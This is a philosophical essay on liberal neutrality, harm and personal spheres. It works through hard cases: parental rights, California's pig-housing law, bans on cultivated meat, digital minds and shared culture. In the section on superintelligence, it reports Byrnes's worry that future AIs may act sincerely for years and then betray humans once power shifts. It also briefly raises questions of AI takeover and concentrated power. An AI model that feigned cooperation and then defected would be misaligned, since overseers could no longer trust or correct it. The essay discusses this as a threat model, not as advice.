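The claims about spheres and harm are each plausible, but it is hard to make both true. If a sphere is whatever a person can do without harming others, then what happens inside it is harmless by definition, but nobody knows how large the sphere is until they settle what counts as harm. If a sphere is a house, a body or a territory, people can locate it easily, but harm can happen inside it. Carlsmith notes that people are not permitted to torture a child in their own living room, even with the blinds drawn.

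Living apart works well for people who care about their own surroundings, such as a Welsh speaker who wants Welsh-speaking neighbours. It also helps people who mind seeing a practice more than they mind its existence. It does not help someone who wants nobody anywhere to read pornography.

Sorting people into like-minded communities also gets harder as the number of questions they care about grows. Suppose people want neighbours who agree with them on ten yes-or-no questions, and every combination of answers is equally common. There are 1,024 combinations, so a country of 10 million could form communities of about 9,800 people. With 20 questions there are 1,048,576 combinations, which leaves fewer than ten people in each community. The problem is smaller in practice, because real opinions cluster and most people will put up with some disagreement. But people also want to live near their parents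 and friends, who will not all give the same answers.

Abundance makes moving, building and starting again cheaper, but some places have no substitute. If two religions want the same holy city, a second city would not satisfy both, however cheaply machines could build it. Distance may also protect people less than it used to, because the technology that makes it cheap to live far away may also make it cheap to watch and interfere with people there.

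### Whether anyone can define harm neutrally

Mill cannot have meant that every loss is a harm, since people lose when a rival gets the job they wanted. Feinberg proposed that harm is a setback to someone's interests that also wrongs them. This excludes losses from fair competition, but it makes harm depend on a theory of what people may rightly do to one another. Daniel could say that a godless street harms his neighbours' souls. A liberal who rejects this must deny either that the neighbours have a spiritual interest in what kind of street they live on or that Ruth wrongs anyone by staying at home on Sundays. It is difficult to deny either without taking some position on religion.

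The definition also matters more once harm becomes the only accepted ground for a complaint. Tailcalled, a commenter on Carlsmith's essay, warns that an AI built to defend boundaries would encourage people to describe whatever they want as a boundary violation. Tailcalled also points out that boundaries cannot explain why parents may have a child vaccinated but may not abuse them, since both involve doing things to the child's body. People distinguish the two by the harm, and they argue bitterly about how to measure it.

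Liberals can answer that they need only a core of harms that nearly every way of life recognises, such as injury, theft and confinement. Carlsmith adds that people usually justify breaking into someone's sphere by the need to stop another violation inside it, such as child abuse, not by the owner's poor use of it. This restriction protects the stamp collector, the drunk in front of the television and the neighbour with a garage full of paperclips.

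The answer works well for disputes among adults who all count morally, but it doesn't help decide who counts. Whether Ruth is meddling in Daniel's diet or defending a victim depends on whether pigs count, so a government must decide that before it can be neutral between their diets. Carlsmith acknowledges this limit, writing that liberalism is not a fully "neutral arbiter" and that drawing its lines probably requires specific human values.

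### Ways of life that shrink under neutral rules

Even rules with a neutral justification will suit some people better than others. Suppose two communities of 1,000 people both let members leave, nobody joins, and each generation would replace itself if nobody left. If one loses 10% of each generation and the other loses 40%, then after three generations the first has 729 people and the second has 216. No official has favoured either community. The second may lose more people simply because it asks more of them, and its elders may have preferred a society in which leaving was harder.

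Rawls accepted that some ways of life would decline under just institutions, and that this could be a real loss. He replied that no society has room for every way of life, so a community's decline is not unfair in itself. Fairness depends on whether its members had the same liberties as everyone else and a fair share of resources. This is a reasonable reply to the elders, although it will not console them.

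Carlsmith gives a more extreme example, based on a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. In his version, the members of a human sect want to spend all their money on making paperclips. They are kind and law-abiding, and cleverer and more productive than other people. They come to own most of the economy without cheating anyone, and make everyone else richer in the process. Eventually they turn most of the galaxies they can reach into paperclips, while the rest of humanity lives freely on a share enormous by present standards.

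The sect has respected every boundary. Carlsmith still calls the result a catastrophic waste, but insists that it is very different from one in which the sect kills people and takes their property. Others may compete with the sect for unclaimed resources, but its tastes do not give them the right to treat it as an invader. Carlsmith concludes that respect for boundaries may not be enough for even a minimally good future, and that some people with power also have to care about things like love and beauty. For anyone who shares this view, some wishes about what distant people do with their resources are not petty, and neutrality leaves those wishes unsatisfied when the stakes are very high.

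### Devlin on shared morality

In 1957 a British government committee recommended that the law stop punishing homosexual acts between consenting men in private. The judge Patrick Devlin attacked its reasoning in a lecture two years later, which he reprinted in *The Enforcement of Morals* (1965). He argued that shared ideas about right and wrong are part of what makes a group of people a society, so the law may punish immorality for the same reason it may punish treason, because both threaten the society's existence. He concluded that no area of private life is in principle exempt from the law.

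Devlin was more cautious in practice. He wanted the law to tolerate as much freedom as society could survive, and to act only where ordinary people, the kind who serve on juries, felt real disgust and not just dislike.

Hart replied in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963) that Devlin was using "society" in two ways. If it means people living together under common institutions, Devlin needed evidence that private vice destroys those institutions, and he had none. If it means the moral views people hold at a given time, then any change in those views ends one society and begins another. That is true by definition, but it doesn't justify imprisoning anyone. Parliament changed the law for England and Wales in 1967, and their common institutions survived.

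Devlin's claim is harder to dismiss if it is narrowed to the claim that neutral institutions need enough people who think them worth keeping and who will obey a court that rules against their own side. A liberal government that teaches children to respect other people's rights is also defending a shared morality, though one that covers much less than Devlin had in mind.

### Raz on good lives

Joseph Raz objected to neutrality from a position much closer to Mill's. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that governments should help people live good lives and may favour valuable pursuits over worthless ones. He prized autonomy, or control over the course of one's own life, but thought it valuable only when people use it to pursue something good.

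Autonomy in this sense requires a range of worthwhile options, and people cannot create many of these alone. Nobody can play in an orchestra without other musicians, or marry in a society without the institution of marriage. Leaving people alone may therefore make them less free if the practices they would have chosen die out.

Raz still kept a version of the harm principle. He argued that prison takes away a person's control over nearly everything, not just the bad choice it is meant to prevent, so governments should generally promote good lives through grants, recognition and education. His view would permit the town to pay for opera but not to imprison people for reading pornography.

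Neutral liberals reply that officials may support the wrong pursuits, and that people who dislike opera have to pay for it. Abundance weakens the second objection, because if machines can build an opera house for almost nothing, football fans give up almost nothing. They can still object that their government has ranked their pleasures below other people's. Raz and the neutral liberals disagree in large part about whether that is a serious wrong or a minor insult.

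Raz's point about shared practices is also a problem for the containment argument. Suppose Daniel's church needs 40 members to keep going, and half of its 60 members leave. Everyone has stayed within their own sphere, but Daniel has still lost a large part of his life. His wish that his neighbours come to church therefore looks partly personal, like the wish for Welsh-speaking neighbours. It gives him a reason to invite them, and perhaps gives the town a reason to help repair the church roof, but it doesn't give him a right to their attendance.

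### People formed by the community they would leave

The option to leave protects people only if they are able to want to leave. Someone who grows up in a closed community may have learned that outsiders are wicked, that leaving means damnation, and that nothing outside is worth having. That person's decision to stay is weak evidence that the community treats them well.

In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas defended a society made up of associations, some of them very illiberal. Members may always leave, but outsiders have no authority to reform an association for its members' sake. Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, argued that the right to leave is least useful to the people who most need it. Girls in some traditional communities get less schooling than boys and marry early, so they are the least able to leave and have the least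 influence if they stay.

Abundance removes only some of the obstacles to leaving a community. Suppose a woman's life in her community is worth 6 to her and life outside would be worth 10. If she leaves, she must pay for housing and training, a loss of 2, and her family will never speak to her again, a loss of 5. The total loss of 7 exceeds the gain of 4, so she stays. If AI provides the housing and training for free, the loss falls to 5, which still exceeds the gain, so she still stays.

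A government could require that everyone learn about other ways of life before adulthood. Nozick thought that children must somehow find out about the alternatives, and saw that their communities might object. The requirement has a neutral justification, since it makes everybody's choice more informed. But its effects are not neutral, and a community that depends on its members' ignorance will regard it as an attack. Liberals who rely on the right to leave probably have to accept the requirement anyway, because otherwise that right does little to justify what goes on inside a community.

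### Liberal institutions in the far future

In their defence of markets and democracy, Goldstein and Salib imagine a future with many inhabited planets, some nearly isolated and mostly self-governing. These planets belong to progressively larger federations, with larger federations having weaker rules. This arrangement resembles Nozick's framework, with elections and redistribution added.

They expect democracy to become more useful as the population becomes more varied. Enhanced humans, simulated humans and AIs of different designs could disagree about more things than people do now, and their weapons could make conflict far more destructive. Voting gives different groups some influence, legislatures let them write explicit compromises, and rights keep a majority from overriding everyone else.

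Goldstein and Salib also hope that public argument will improve people's values, but this hope is hard to reconcile with the containment argument. MacAskill had worried that people would avoid moral truths they did not want to hear. Goldstein and Salib answer that avoidance is risky. A visionary who retreats to the desert may die there, while one who stays to preach may be persuaded by somebody else. But the containment argument assumes that abundance lets communities live apart comfortably. If so, they can also avoid argument for as long as they like, and their isolation would preserve bad values as well as keep the peace.

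Cheap copying creates a different problem, because someone could make millions of AIs that share their politics. If each had a vote, whoever bought the most computing power would win the election. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a constitution could cap the share of votes held by AIs, limit how fast they reproduce, or require new AIs to vary randomly in ideology or to have basic liberal values. Requiring new citizens to hold certain values goes well beyond ordinary neutrality, although liberals could defend it as necessary for having elections at all.

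Goldstein and Salib also consider what should happen if a superintelligent AI did the equivalent of millions of years of moral philosophy and reached conclusions that most people reject. The liberal course is to let the AI publish its proposals and defend them in public, but give it no special power to carry them out. Goldstein and Salib suspect that the AI might not persuade many people. Rawls's argument supports the same restraint, since people can sometimes reasonably reject even a correct view.

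### The quilt

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), a group mostly at Google DeepMind, start from disagreement and do not expect it to end. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, they criticise the assumption, which they find in much writing on AI alignment, that rational people with enough time and information would converge on a single ethics. They prefer the philosopher Richard Rorty's image of moral progress as sewing a large quilt of many colours. Each community is a patch with its own norms, and the stitches are courts, legislatures, customs and habits of compromise.

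They judge an AI system by whether it behaves appropriately where it is. A risky joke may suit an assistant for comedy writers but not one that handles technical support. Leibo and colleagues propose four design principles:

- **Contextual grounding.** AI systems should have information about the situation they are in, including local customs and people's roles.
- **Community customization.** Communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
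- **Continual adaptation.** Systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval as norms change.
- **Polycentric governance.** Users, developers, platforms and regulators should share authority over what counts as appropriate.

One company could supply a general model with basic safety limits, and others could adapt it to each setting.

If Leibo and colleagues are right that institutions hold societies together without agreement on values, Devlin was wrong to think societies need such agreement. But they concede that pluralism often relies on widely shared procedures and on condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes, which is close to the narrower version of Devlin's claim.

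The quilt differs from the containment argument because its communities make claims that affect outsiders. A religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, and environmental groups lobby for rules that bind everybody. Leibo and colleagues think a robust society must often manage such claims rather than simply reject them. They also doubt that minimal principles can be neutral, since the people who write them bring assumptions from their own traditions.

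This is more realistic than a world of sealed spheres, but it leaves open the hardest decision, which is what the wider society should settle and what each community should. Ruth would put a ban on pig farming among the limits set by the wider society, and Daniel would leave the matter to each community. It is sensible to advise them to negotiate, but a court would still need a way to decide the case if they failed to agree. The quilt also resembles what Rawls called a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while it benefits from it. Rawls wanted people to support fair institutions for moral reasons, because a side that is only keeping a truce may break it once it is strong enough.

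### Whether boundaries would survive superintelligence

Advanced AI could upset the balance of power on which such a truce depends. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Steven Byrnes lists beliefs that make people doubt that boundaries will be respected in a future with AI, though he takes no firm position on them. One is that enforceable boundaries are a "temporary luxury" of immature technology. Microscopic machines that cross boundaries might be much easier to build than machines that stay within them, or than defences to keep intruding machines out. People may also be able to create sentient minds on home computers, where nobody else could see what happens to those minds.

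Cooperation might also lose its advantages. Humans have to treat others well to keep them as allies, but an AI could make copies of itself instead. Byrnes adds that few humans will behave sincerely for years and then betray their friends as soon as circumstances change, but that future AIs may.

Carlsmith accepts that the practical benefits of tolerance often depend on the parties having roughly comparable power. In many of the scenarios that frighten people, either the AIs or the humans hold all the power. Carlsmith thinks it is too early to assume such an outcome, and that even on the way to one there may be important stages in which humans and AIs are evenly enough matched to gain from fair terms.

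Leibo and colleagues treat concentrated power as the central danger, whether humans or AIs hold it. They propose dividing authority so that no part of society can dominate the whole, and designing feedback mechanisms that become stronger when someone tries to manipulate them. They do not explain how to build such mechanisms, which would be the difficult part.

Goldstein and Salib observe that no institution in history has had uncontested military and economic dominance, and that elections, divided government and individual rights all help prevent it. The historical record is weaker evidence than it seems, because past rulers needed soldiers and workers who could refuse to cooperate. Goldstein and Salib answer part of this worry by arguing that a state that funded itself by taxing privately owned AIs would still depend on their owners, who could withhold the revenue or threaten to stop production,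 much as workers strike today. This safeguard is strongest if ownership is widespread, and it works only if the owners can switch off their AIs in practice.

A single enforcer strong enough to guard every sphere would remove the need for any balance. But it could also close Daniel's shed or send Ruth's son to church, so the two would again be fighting over who controls the AI.

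## Children, animals, digital minds and shared surroundings as hard cases

An AI that guarded everyone's sphere would have to know what each sphere contains. Ruth's son lives in her house and Daniel's pigs live in his shed, but that alone doesn't make the boy just part of how Ruth lives, or the pigs part of how Daniel does. Digital minds, meaning AI systems or simulated people that might be moral patients, could one day raise the same problem by existing on somebody's home computer. A town's language and manners pose the opposite problem because they don't belong to any one household.

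Four questions bring out how these cases differ:

1. Is there a third being with claims of its own?
2. Can that being consent, or leave?
3. Would the dispute end if the people who disagree lived apart?
4. Who decides what the being is owed?

### Children and their parents

Few people doubt that a child has claims of its own. Ruth's wishes about her son's upbringing are external preferences by the definitions used so far, because he is another person. But the law often treats such wishes as though they concerned the parent's own life.

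A recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025). The school board of Montgomery County, Maryland, introduced five storybooks with gay and transgender characters for children up to fifth grade (about age eleven). In one, a girl worries that her favourite uncle will have less time for her once he marries another man. At first the schools excused children whose parents asked. Within a year the board ended this, because the requests disrupted lessons and because it feared that children with gay parents would feel stigmatised when classmates left the room. Muslim and Christian parents sued, and the Court sided with them, six to three. It ordered the schools to warn parents about such books and excuse their children while the case continued.

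The majority asked whether the lessons posed "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs the parents wanted to pass on. The phrase comes from *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, a 1972 case in which Amish parents won the right to take their children out of school after eighth grade. Under this test, parents don't need to show that a lesson would make the child's life worse. The Court treats their wish about the child as part of their own religious practice, and so counts an external preference as part of their personal sphere.

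The Court also held that the option of private school or homeschooling did not defeat the parents' claim, since a government may not offer free schooling on condition that parents accept a burden on their religion. Maryland also requires children to attend school, so parents who keep their children out of public school risk fines or even prison unless they find an adequate substitute they can afford. A free AI tutor would make the substitute affordable, but it would not change the Court's view that the government may not impose that condition.

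Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that public schools let children of all faiths practise living in a multicultural society, and that children cannot do this if schools must shield them from ideas their parents reject. She expected schools that could not afford lawsuits to drop the books, so that some parents' objections would decide what everyone else's children read. Defenders of the ruling also appeal to diversity. Uddin, in *When inclusion becomes compulsion*, interprets it as being about what living in a pluralist society requires when the state gives young children moral instruction.

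Excusing a child is a fairly neutral compromise between the parents and the majority, because the books stay in the classroom. It is less neutral between religious and secular parents, because many of the parents who asked the Maryland schools to excuse their children gave no religious reason, and a ruling about religious exercise doesn't cover them. The compromise also leaves out the child's own view. In the Amish case, Justice William Douglas dissented in part because the Court had not heard from two of the three teenagers whose schooling it was deciding.

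The best-known statement of the child's side of the argument is Feinberg's 1980 essay, *The Child's Right to an Open Future*. A small child cannot yet choose a career or a religion, but adults can permanently take away the child's chance to choose one later. Feinberg thought that children therefore have rights that adults hold in trust until the children are old enough to use them.

Taken strictly, this is too demanding. A child who spends hours on the violin has less time for swimming, and someone who grows up without religion may never be able to believe as Daniel does. A more modest version requires parents to leave a child with a reasonable range of lives and the ability to judge between them. Ruth and Daniel could each meet this requirement while raising children very differently. But even this version isn't neutral, since it places the ability to choose a way of life above the security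 of never having to choose.

German law gives the public's interest far more weight than American law does. It requires children to attend school, with almost no exception for homeschooling. When Dirk and Petra Wunderlich refused to send their four children, a court took away part of their parental authority, and in August 2013 officials placed the children in a home for three weeks. In *Wunderlich v. Germany* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights found that this did not violate the family's rights. In a German case from 2006, it had accepted the aim of preventing "parallel societies" and of teaching children to live with people who think differently.

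That aim is an external preference of the German public. It is defensible because the children will grow up to vote and to judge one another in court, and it resembles Sotomayor's argument. But an American family with the Wunderlichs' convictions can teach its children at home, so parents who would have the final say in Maryland don't have it in Germany. Neutrality alone doesn't justify either country's policy.

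Governments also overrule parents who want to allow something. Florida bans social media accounts for children under 14, even if their parents approve, and requires parental consent at 14 and 15. In October 2026 a federal appeals court let the state enforce the law, as CBS News' *Appeals court lets Florida enforce social media ban for kids under 14* reports. The court thought the law would probably survive a full challenge because it protects minors from addiction without restricting much more speech than necessary. NetChoice, a trade group that sued, wants parents to stay "in the driver's seat". Florida's reason is paternalistic, but Mill exempted children from his objection to paternalism, so the dispute is over whether parents or the state should decide for them.

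### What AI puts in parents' hands

Parents have never had complete control over their children's upbringing, partly because they needed help. Few can teach chemistry, so they send their children to people they did not choose. Over thirteen years of school, at 180 days a year and six and a half hours a day, a child spends about 15,000 hours among other people's children and opinions. An AI tutor that could teach the whole syllabus at home would remove the practical need for those hours. A country that still wanted children to mix would have to defend mixing for its own sake, as Germany does.

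An AI tutor could also follow the parents' wishes more closely than any human teacher. It could teach physics well and never mention that people leave the church, or it could treat every religious question as a symptom of confusion. The same tutor could instead tell a child in a closed community about ways of life that nobody there has seen. The technology suits both uses equally well, so the outcome depends on who sets the tutor's instructions.

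AI companions, characters that people talk to as friends, reach further into a child's life. A child who has begun to doubt the family's beliefs may have nobody else to ask. If the companion reports the conversation to the parents, the child loses the privacy in which people usually begin to change their minds, and older children can reasonably object to that. If it keeps the conversation secret, parents can reasonably object that a company has given their child a confidant they cannot supervise, and that the company may have a commercial reason to keep the child talking.

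Embryo selection lets parents make their choice before birth. Clinics can already score the embryos from a couple's fertility treatment by adding up the small effects of many genes. Suppose the predicted scores for a couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 3 points on some trait. The best of five embryos is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing it gains about 3.5 points. The best of ten gains about 4.6. If technology made it cheap to produce a thousand embryos, the gain would rise only to about 9.7, unless the predictions also improved.

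The child's open future is a poor guide when parents choose between embryos, because the child they pick would not have existed if they had picked differently. That child can hardly complain of having lost a future that a sibling would have had. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Some governments limit the choice anyway. Since 2008, British law has forbidden clinics to prefer an embryo they know has a gene for a serious disability, so a deaf couple cannot choose a deaf child over a hearing one this way.

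Selecting embryos for temperament would be a harder case. Nobody today can accurately predict from an embryo how devout or obedient a child will be. Parents who could might choose a child unlikely to leave their community, and that child's later decision to stay would be even weaker evidence that the community had treated them well. Parents' choices also affect people outside the family. If every couple selects for height, no child stands out for being tall, and people who valued the earlier variety lose it.

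Living apart does little to settle any of these disputes. If Ruth moves to another town, Daniel will no longer see her son go without religion, but the boy will still have only the upbringing she gives him. Societies have to draw lines between who decides what for a child, though they can argue about where. They mostly draw them by the child's age and the seriousness of the decision. Parents decide by default, the state enforces a minimum standard, and the child gains a larger say each year.

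### Pigs in California

Unlike a child, a pig will never grow up to judge how people treated it. It cannot consent to being kept in a shed and cannot leave it, and people disagree about whether it has any claims.

In 2018, California voters approved Proposition 12, which bars the sale of pork, veal and eggs from animals without enough room to turn around, lie down and stretch their limbs. The law covers meat from any state, which matters because Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork and their own farms produce hardly any of it. More than 7.5 million people, or 63% of voters, supported it, according to *In win for animals, the Save Our Bacon Act is excluded*, from the campaign group Humane World for Animals. Massachusetts had passed a similar law two years earlier.

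Supporters can describe Proposition 12 as a rule about their own shopping, since they don't want to eat meat from caged pigs or help pay for the cages. That preference is personal, and a label would satisfy it while leaving the 37% who voted against the measure free to buy what they liked. The ban makes sense only as a way to protect the pigs, or to enforce a moralistic preference about how farmers in Iowa should treat them.

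Pork producers asked the US Supreme Court to strike down the law, arguing that it burdened trade between states, and lost 5–4 in 2023. In one part of the opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch, with two colleagues, doubted that judges could weigh higher costs for some people against moral benefits for others, and thought voters should do it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who disagreed with the result, worried that other states might use the same power to ban the sale of fruit picked by illegal immigrants, or of goods from firms whose health insurance did not cover abortion. Such laws would let a large state's voters impose their external preferences on people who have no vote there.

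Kavanaugh's examples are worrying, but they differ from the pig cages because a grown fruit picker, unlike a pig, can say what would help, and may well prefer the job to the ban. As with Daniel's shed, leaving the farmer free to decide takes a side on whether the pigs matter morally.

The Court suggested that the producers could take their complaint to Congress (Barnett, 2026, *Hinson bullish Senate will keep 'Save Our Bacon Act' in Farm Bill*), and they have tried repeatedly. A 2023 bill stalled, and the Save Our Bacon Act followed in July 2025 (Straight Arrow News, *The $30M fight over pigs, pork and state power*). It would stop a state from applying its own housing standards to animals raised elsewhere. The House of Representatives put it into the farm bill, which sets American agricultural policy, and passed the bill 224 to 200 in April 2026.

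The Senate's version leaves the provision out. *‘If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market’* (Moynihan, 2026) reported on 30 November that the Senate needed 60 votes to pass any farm bill and that Democrats would take control of both chambers in January. John Boozman, the Republican chair of the Senate's agriculture committee, supports overriding Proposition 12 but has said that no Democrat would vote for it. *Clock is ticking on Farm Bill 2.0* (Wyant, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still rushing to finish the bill on 4 December, and that livestock rules were among the disputes. Proposition 12 therefore remains in force. The pork company Triumph Foods is still suing to overturn it, although *Prop 12 lawsuit survives key ruling* (Neeley, 2026) reported in July that a court had dismissed most of the claims.

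Much of this fight is about trade, state powers and money rather than what people owe pigs. Supporters of the override say that producers have a right to sell across state lines. Opponents reply that states have a right to protect farm animals, as The New Lede's *Controversial Farm Bill measure targeting state animal laws heads to Senate showdown* reports. Farmers are also divided over money. The producers' lobby cites a study in which the price of products covered by the law rose nearly 20% in California. But Joe Maxwell, a Missouri hog farmer who opposes the override, earns about 5% more for the hogs he sells there.

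Experts have not settled the dispute either. In Vet Times' *Farm Bill advances without controversial act amid welfare row* (2026), the American Veterinary Medical Association calls the California requirements "not scientifically based" and says they limit vets' ability to meet an animal's specific needs. An association of pig vets wants each farm and its vets to choose the housing. The Animal Welfare Institute answers that the association is defending cages too small for an animal to turn around in. Vets can measure injuries and stress in each kind of housing, but they have no special authority on how to weigh a pig's discomfort against the price of bacon.

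Living apart does not help here. Most Californian voters will never see the farms in question, but they still cared about how the pigs there are treated. If pigs count morally, moving away from a bad farm helps the person who moves but not the pigs.

### Cultivated meat in Florida

Cheap meat grown from cells, or cultivated meat, might have eased the quarrel over pigs, but several American states have banned its sale.

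Florida became the first US state to ban the sale of cultivated meat in May 2024. Judge Brasher (2026), writing for a federal appeals court in *Upside Foods Inc v. Commissioner, Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services*, describes the law. Anyone who sells or distributes cultivated meat, or makes it for sale, commits a misdemeanor, and a restaurant can lose its permit and be fined up to $5,000 for each violation. The Food and Drug Administration had already told Upside Foods, a Californian company that grows chicken from cells, that it had no questions about the product's safety. The Department of Agriculture had approved the product's label and inspects the company's plant.

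The law's supporters stressed that the product was experimental and threatened Florida's farmers. When Governor Ron DeSantis signed the law, he also presented it as resistance to a global elite that wanted to change what people eat. Wilton Simpson, the state's agriculture commissioner, called the ban one of the "fights worth having now" (Southeast AgNet, *Florida Fake Meat Ban Withstands Appeals Court Challenge*, 2026). Upside says in its complaint that when Florida enacted the law, the state did not claim cultivated meat was less healthy or safe than other meat (DTN, *Florida Lab Meat Ban Survives Appeal*, 2026).

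People who want to ban cultivated meat object to meat made without slaughtering an animal. Adults who buy it have consented to eating it, and no one else suffers, since cells in a tank have no experiences. Farmers would lose sales, but only to fair competition. So the harm principle would allow rules on safety and honest labels, but not a ban based on dislike.

South Dakota's governor, Larry Rhoden, expressed the liberal view when he vetoed a permanent ban on lab-grown meat early in 2026. Western Livestock Journal's *SD governor signs lab-grown meat moratorium* quotes his letter, which says it's "against our values to ban products just because we don't like them". He then signed a five-year moratorium, which he defended as time for study and for courts to rule on other states' bans. It runs until 30 June 2031, and sellers risk up to 30 days in jail. A temporary ban is easier to defend as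 caution about a new food, but five years is a long time to wait for lawsuits elsewhere.

South Dakota is now one of eight states that forbid the sale of cell-cultured meat, along with Alabama, Florida, Indiana, Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska and Texas. CSG Midwest explains in *Cell-cultured meat remains focus of new laws and legislation across the Midwest* (2026) that Nebraska classes the product as "adulterated" food, which turns a dispute over taste into a matter of fraud. The restrictions in Indiana and Texas expire in 2027 unless lawmakers extend them. Opeyemi points out in *Lab-Grown Meat Is Hitting Grocery Shelves* that the laws target commerce and do not necessarily forbid anyone to eat the meat.

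Brasher's court ruled in March 2026 that federal law on poultry inspection does not override Florida's ban. It did not decide whether the ban unfairly discriminates against companies from other states, and Upside is still pursuing that claim. The outcome also matters for the pigs, because if people who dislike cultivated meat can keep it off the market, abundance will not provide the substitute that might have ended the older dispute.

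### Digital minds in private

Mistreating a digital mind might take only a home computer and make no noise, whereas someone who mistreats a pig needs a shed, feed and a way to keep neighbours from hearing it. The earlier worry about sentient minds on private machines therefore also concerns the personal sphere, because the privacy that protects a person's diary would also protect this possible cruelty.

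Because copying is cheap, one person could mistreat digital minds on a scale that is hard to grasp. Suppose that running one simulated person for a year costs $1. A man with $10,000 could create 10,000 people, make each of them miserable for a year, then delete them and start again. Even if there is only one chance in a hundred that such programs feel anything, the expected number of victims is 100 a year. This kind of calculation needs care, because with enough copies we would seem obliged to act on even an absurdly small probability. But it does show why doubt about whether a program can feel is little reassurance when someone can run it a million times.

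Ruth's complaint about the man would depend entirely on whether the simulated people can feel. If they feel nothing, she objects to an ugly private game, and her wish to stop it resembles the wish that nobody should read pornography at home. If they do feel, he is torturing them. He may press the same keys in both cases, so a rule that is neutral about moral status can't distinguish them.

The public disagrees about whether AI systems are sentient, and survey results depend on how the question is asked. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis et al., 2025) reports 3,500 responses that the Sentience Institute collected from US adults in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, one in five thought that some AI system was already sentient, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 69% wanted to ban its development. *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language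 models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024) had 300 US residents rate ChatGPT's capacity for experience from 1 to 100, and two thirds gave it more than the minimum score. That majority includes anyone who chose 5 out of 100, though such a person would probably answer no to a yes-or-no question.

Researchers are not much more certain. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues report a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public. The median researcher saw a 25% chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and a 70% chance by 2100. The median member of the public said 30% and 60%. More people in both groups supported welfare protections for such systems than opposed them, though support was far lower than for protecting animals. AI systems have changed a great deal since the survey, so opinion may have moved.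 A survey of opinion also can't establish whether a program suffers.

Some state legislatures have acted before there is clear evidence about whether AI systems are sentient. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies legal personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, natural features and inanimate objects. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. A bill that Ohio legislators introduced in 2025 goes further. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from marrying or owning property.

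A state can deny digital minds legal personhood and still protect them. Companies are legal persons even though they feel nothing, and cruelty laws protect dogs, which aren't legal persons. Idaho could therefore forbid the torture of digital minds without giving them the right to sue or own a house. Legislators also have sensible reasons to refuse personhood, such as stopping companies from blaming their software for the damage it does. The Ohio bill's declaration is different because legislators would be using a vote to answer a question about what goes on inside a machine.

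Asking the digital mind may not help. A program that has learned from human writing can describe pain fluently whether or not it feels any, and its designer can train it to say that it is content. Even if it is content, the designer may have built it to want whatever its owner wants, which is more control than parents have over their children's wishes. The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended making robots that truly enjoy serving people, since serving would not frustrate their wishes. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza object that if such beings have full moral status, making them happy to serve fails to respect them, and would seem monstrous if anyone did it to a human child. Their objection is persuasive, at least for minds much like ours.

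A digital mind also can't leave. Its owner controls the computer it runs on, and if one copy escapes or refuses to cooperate, the owner can start another from a recent backup. If people who approve of such treatment leave to found their own community, they take the victims with them.

Laws protecting digital minds would be hard to enforce even if everyone agreed on which programs they covered. Suppose that a town has a million homes and that people are mistreating digital minds in 100 of them. An automatic scan that catches 90% of those homes and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would report 90 guilty households and 9,999 innocent ones. Searching every flagged home would therefore invade the privacy of innocent people more than 99% of the time. Society would have to decide how much privacy to give up to protect digital minds. Regulating the companies that design such minds or rent out large computers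 would be less intrusive, but it would miss anyone who could run a mind on their own machine.

### Surroundings that everyone shares

With language, public space and manners, one person's choice changes what other people can choose, and there may be no victim whose status anyone needs to settle. Suppose ten families in a Welsh village speak Welsh. The first will keep speaking it even alone, the second only if at least two families speak it, and so on up to the tenth, which wants all ten. Everyone is satisfied until the first family moves away for work. The tenth then switches to English because only nine Welsh-speaking families are left. That leaves eight, so the ninth switches too, and the rest follow one by one until nobody in the village speaks Welsh. None of the families wronged anyone by taking a job elsewhere or switching to English.

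Opportunities for human company can shrink in the same way. Among 100 people who like to talk to strangers, there are 4,950 possible pairs. If half of them come to prefer AI companions and stay at home, only 1,225 pairs remain, a drop of about three quarters. Each person who stays home is only choosing how to spend their own evening, but someone who still wants human company can't restore those lost opportunities alone.

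In *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, Frischmann and Selinger apply this kind of reasoning to humanity as a whole. By "humanity" they mean a set of ideals about who people are and want to become, which each generation inherits and maintains through its institutions. They call these ideals a shared resource, and think people who have benefited from them owe it to later generations to pass them on, as Abraham Lincoln argued in 1838 about law and liberty. Technology that thinks, chooses and socialises on people's behalf could erode these ideals without anyone intending it.

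Their main thought experiment starts from Nozick's experience machine, which would give anyone who plugged in a lifetime of blissful illusions. Nozick asked whether a person would choose to plug in. In Frischmann and Selinger's version, there is no separate machine to plug into. Instead, companies gradually connect smart devices into an environment that covers the Earth and gives everyone as much happiness as possible at the lowest cost. The cheapest way to do this might be to lower people's expectations until they were easy to satisfy. Building such a world would in effect plug everybody in, so Frischmann and Selinger think it would conflict with freedom even if everyone in it were happy.

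The philosopher Peter Singer, whom Frischmann and Selinger consulted, was less troubled. He said that if the machine could give all sentient beings the greatest possible happiness forever, that would be worth more than democracy. Frischmann and Selinger admit that the choice would be hard if the only alternative were the world as it is. But they say people can build better worlds than either, and they ask for environments that people can switch off and that do not determine people's choices.

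A liberal can accept most of this, because the machine's builders impose a way of life on everyone. The disagreement begins when each person can choose whether to plug in and most do. Those who stay outside would find that the orchestras had disbanded and few people wanted to argue about politics. If humanity is a common resource, the people who plug in are using it up, much as villagers may use up a common field by grazing too many sheep on it.

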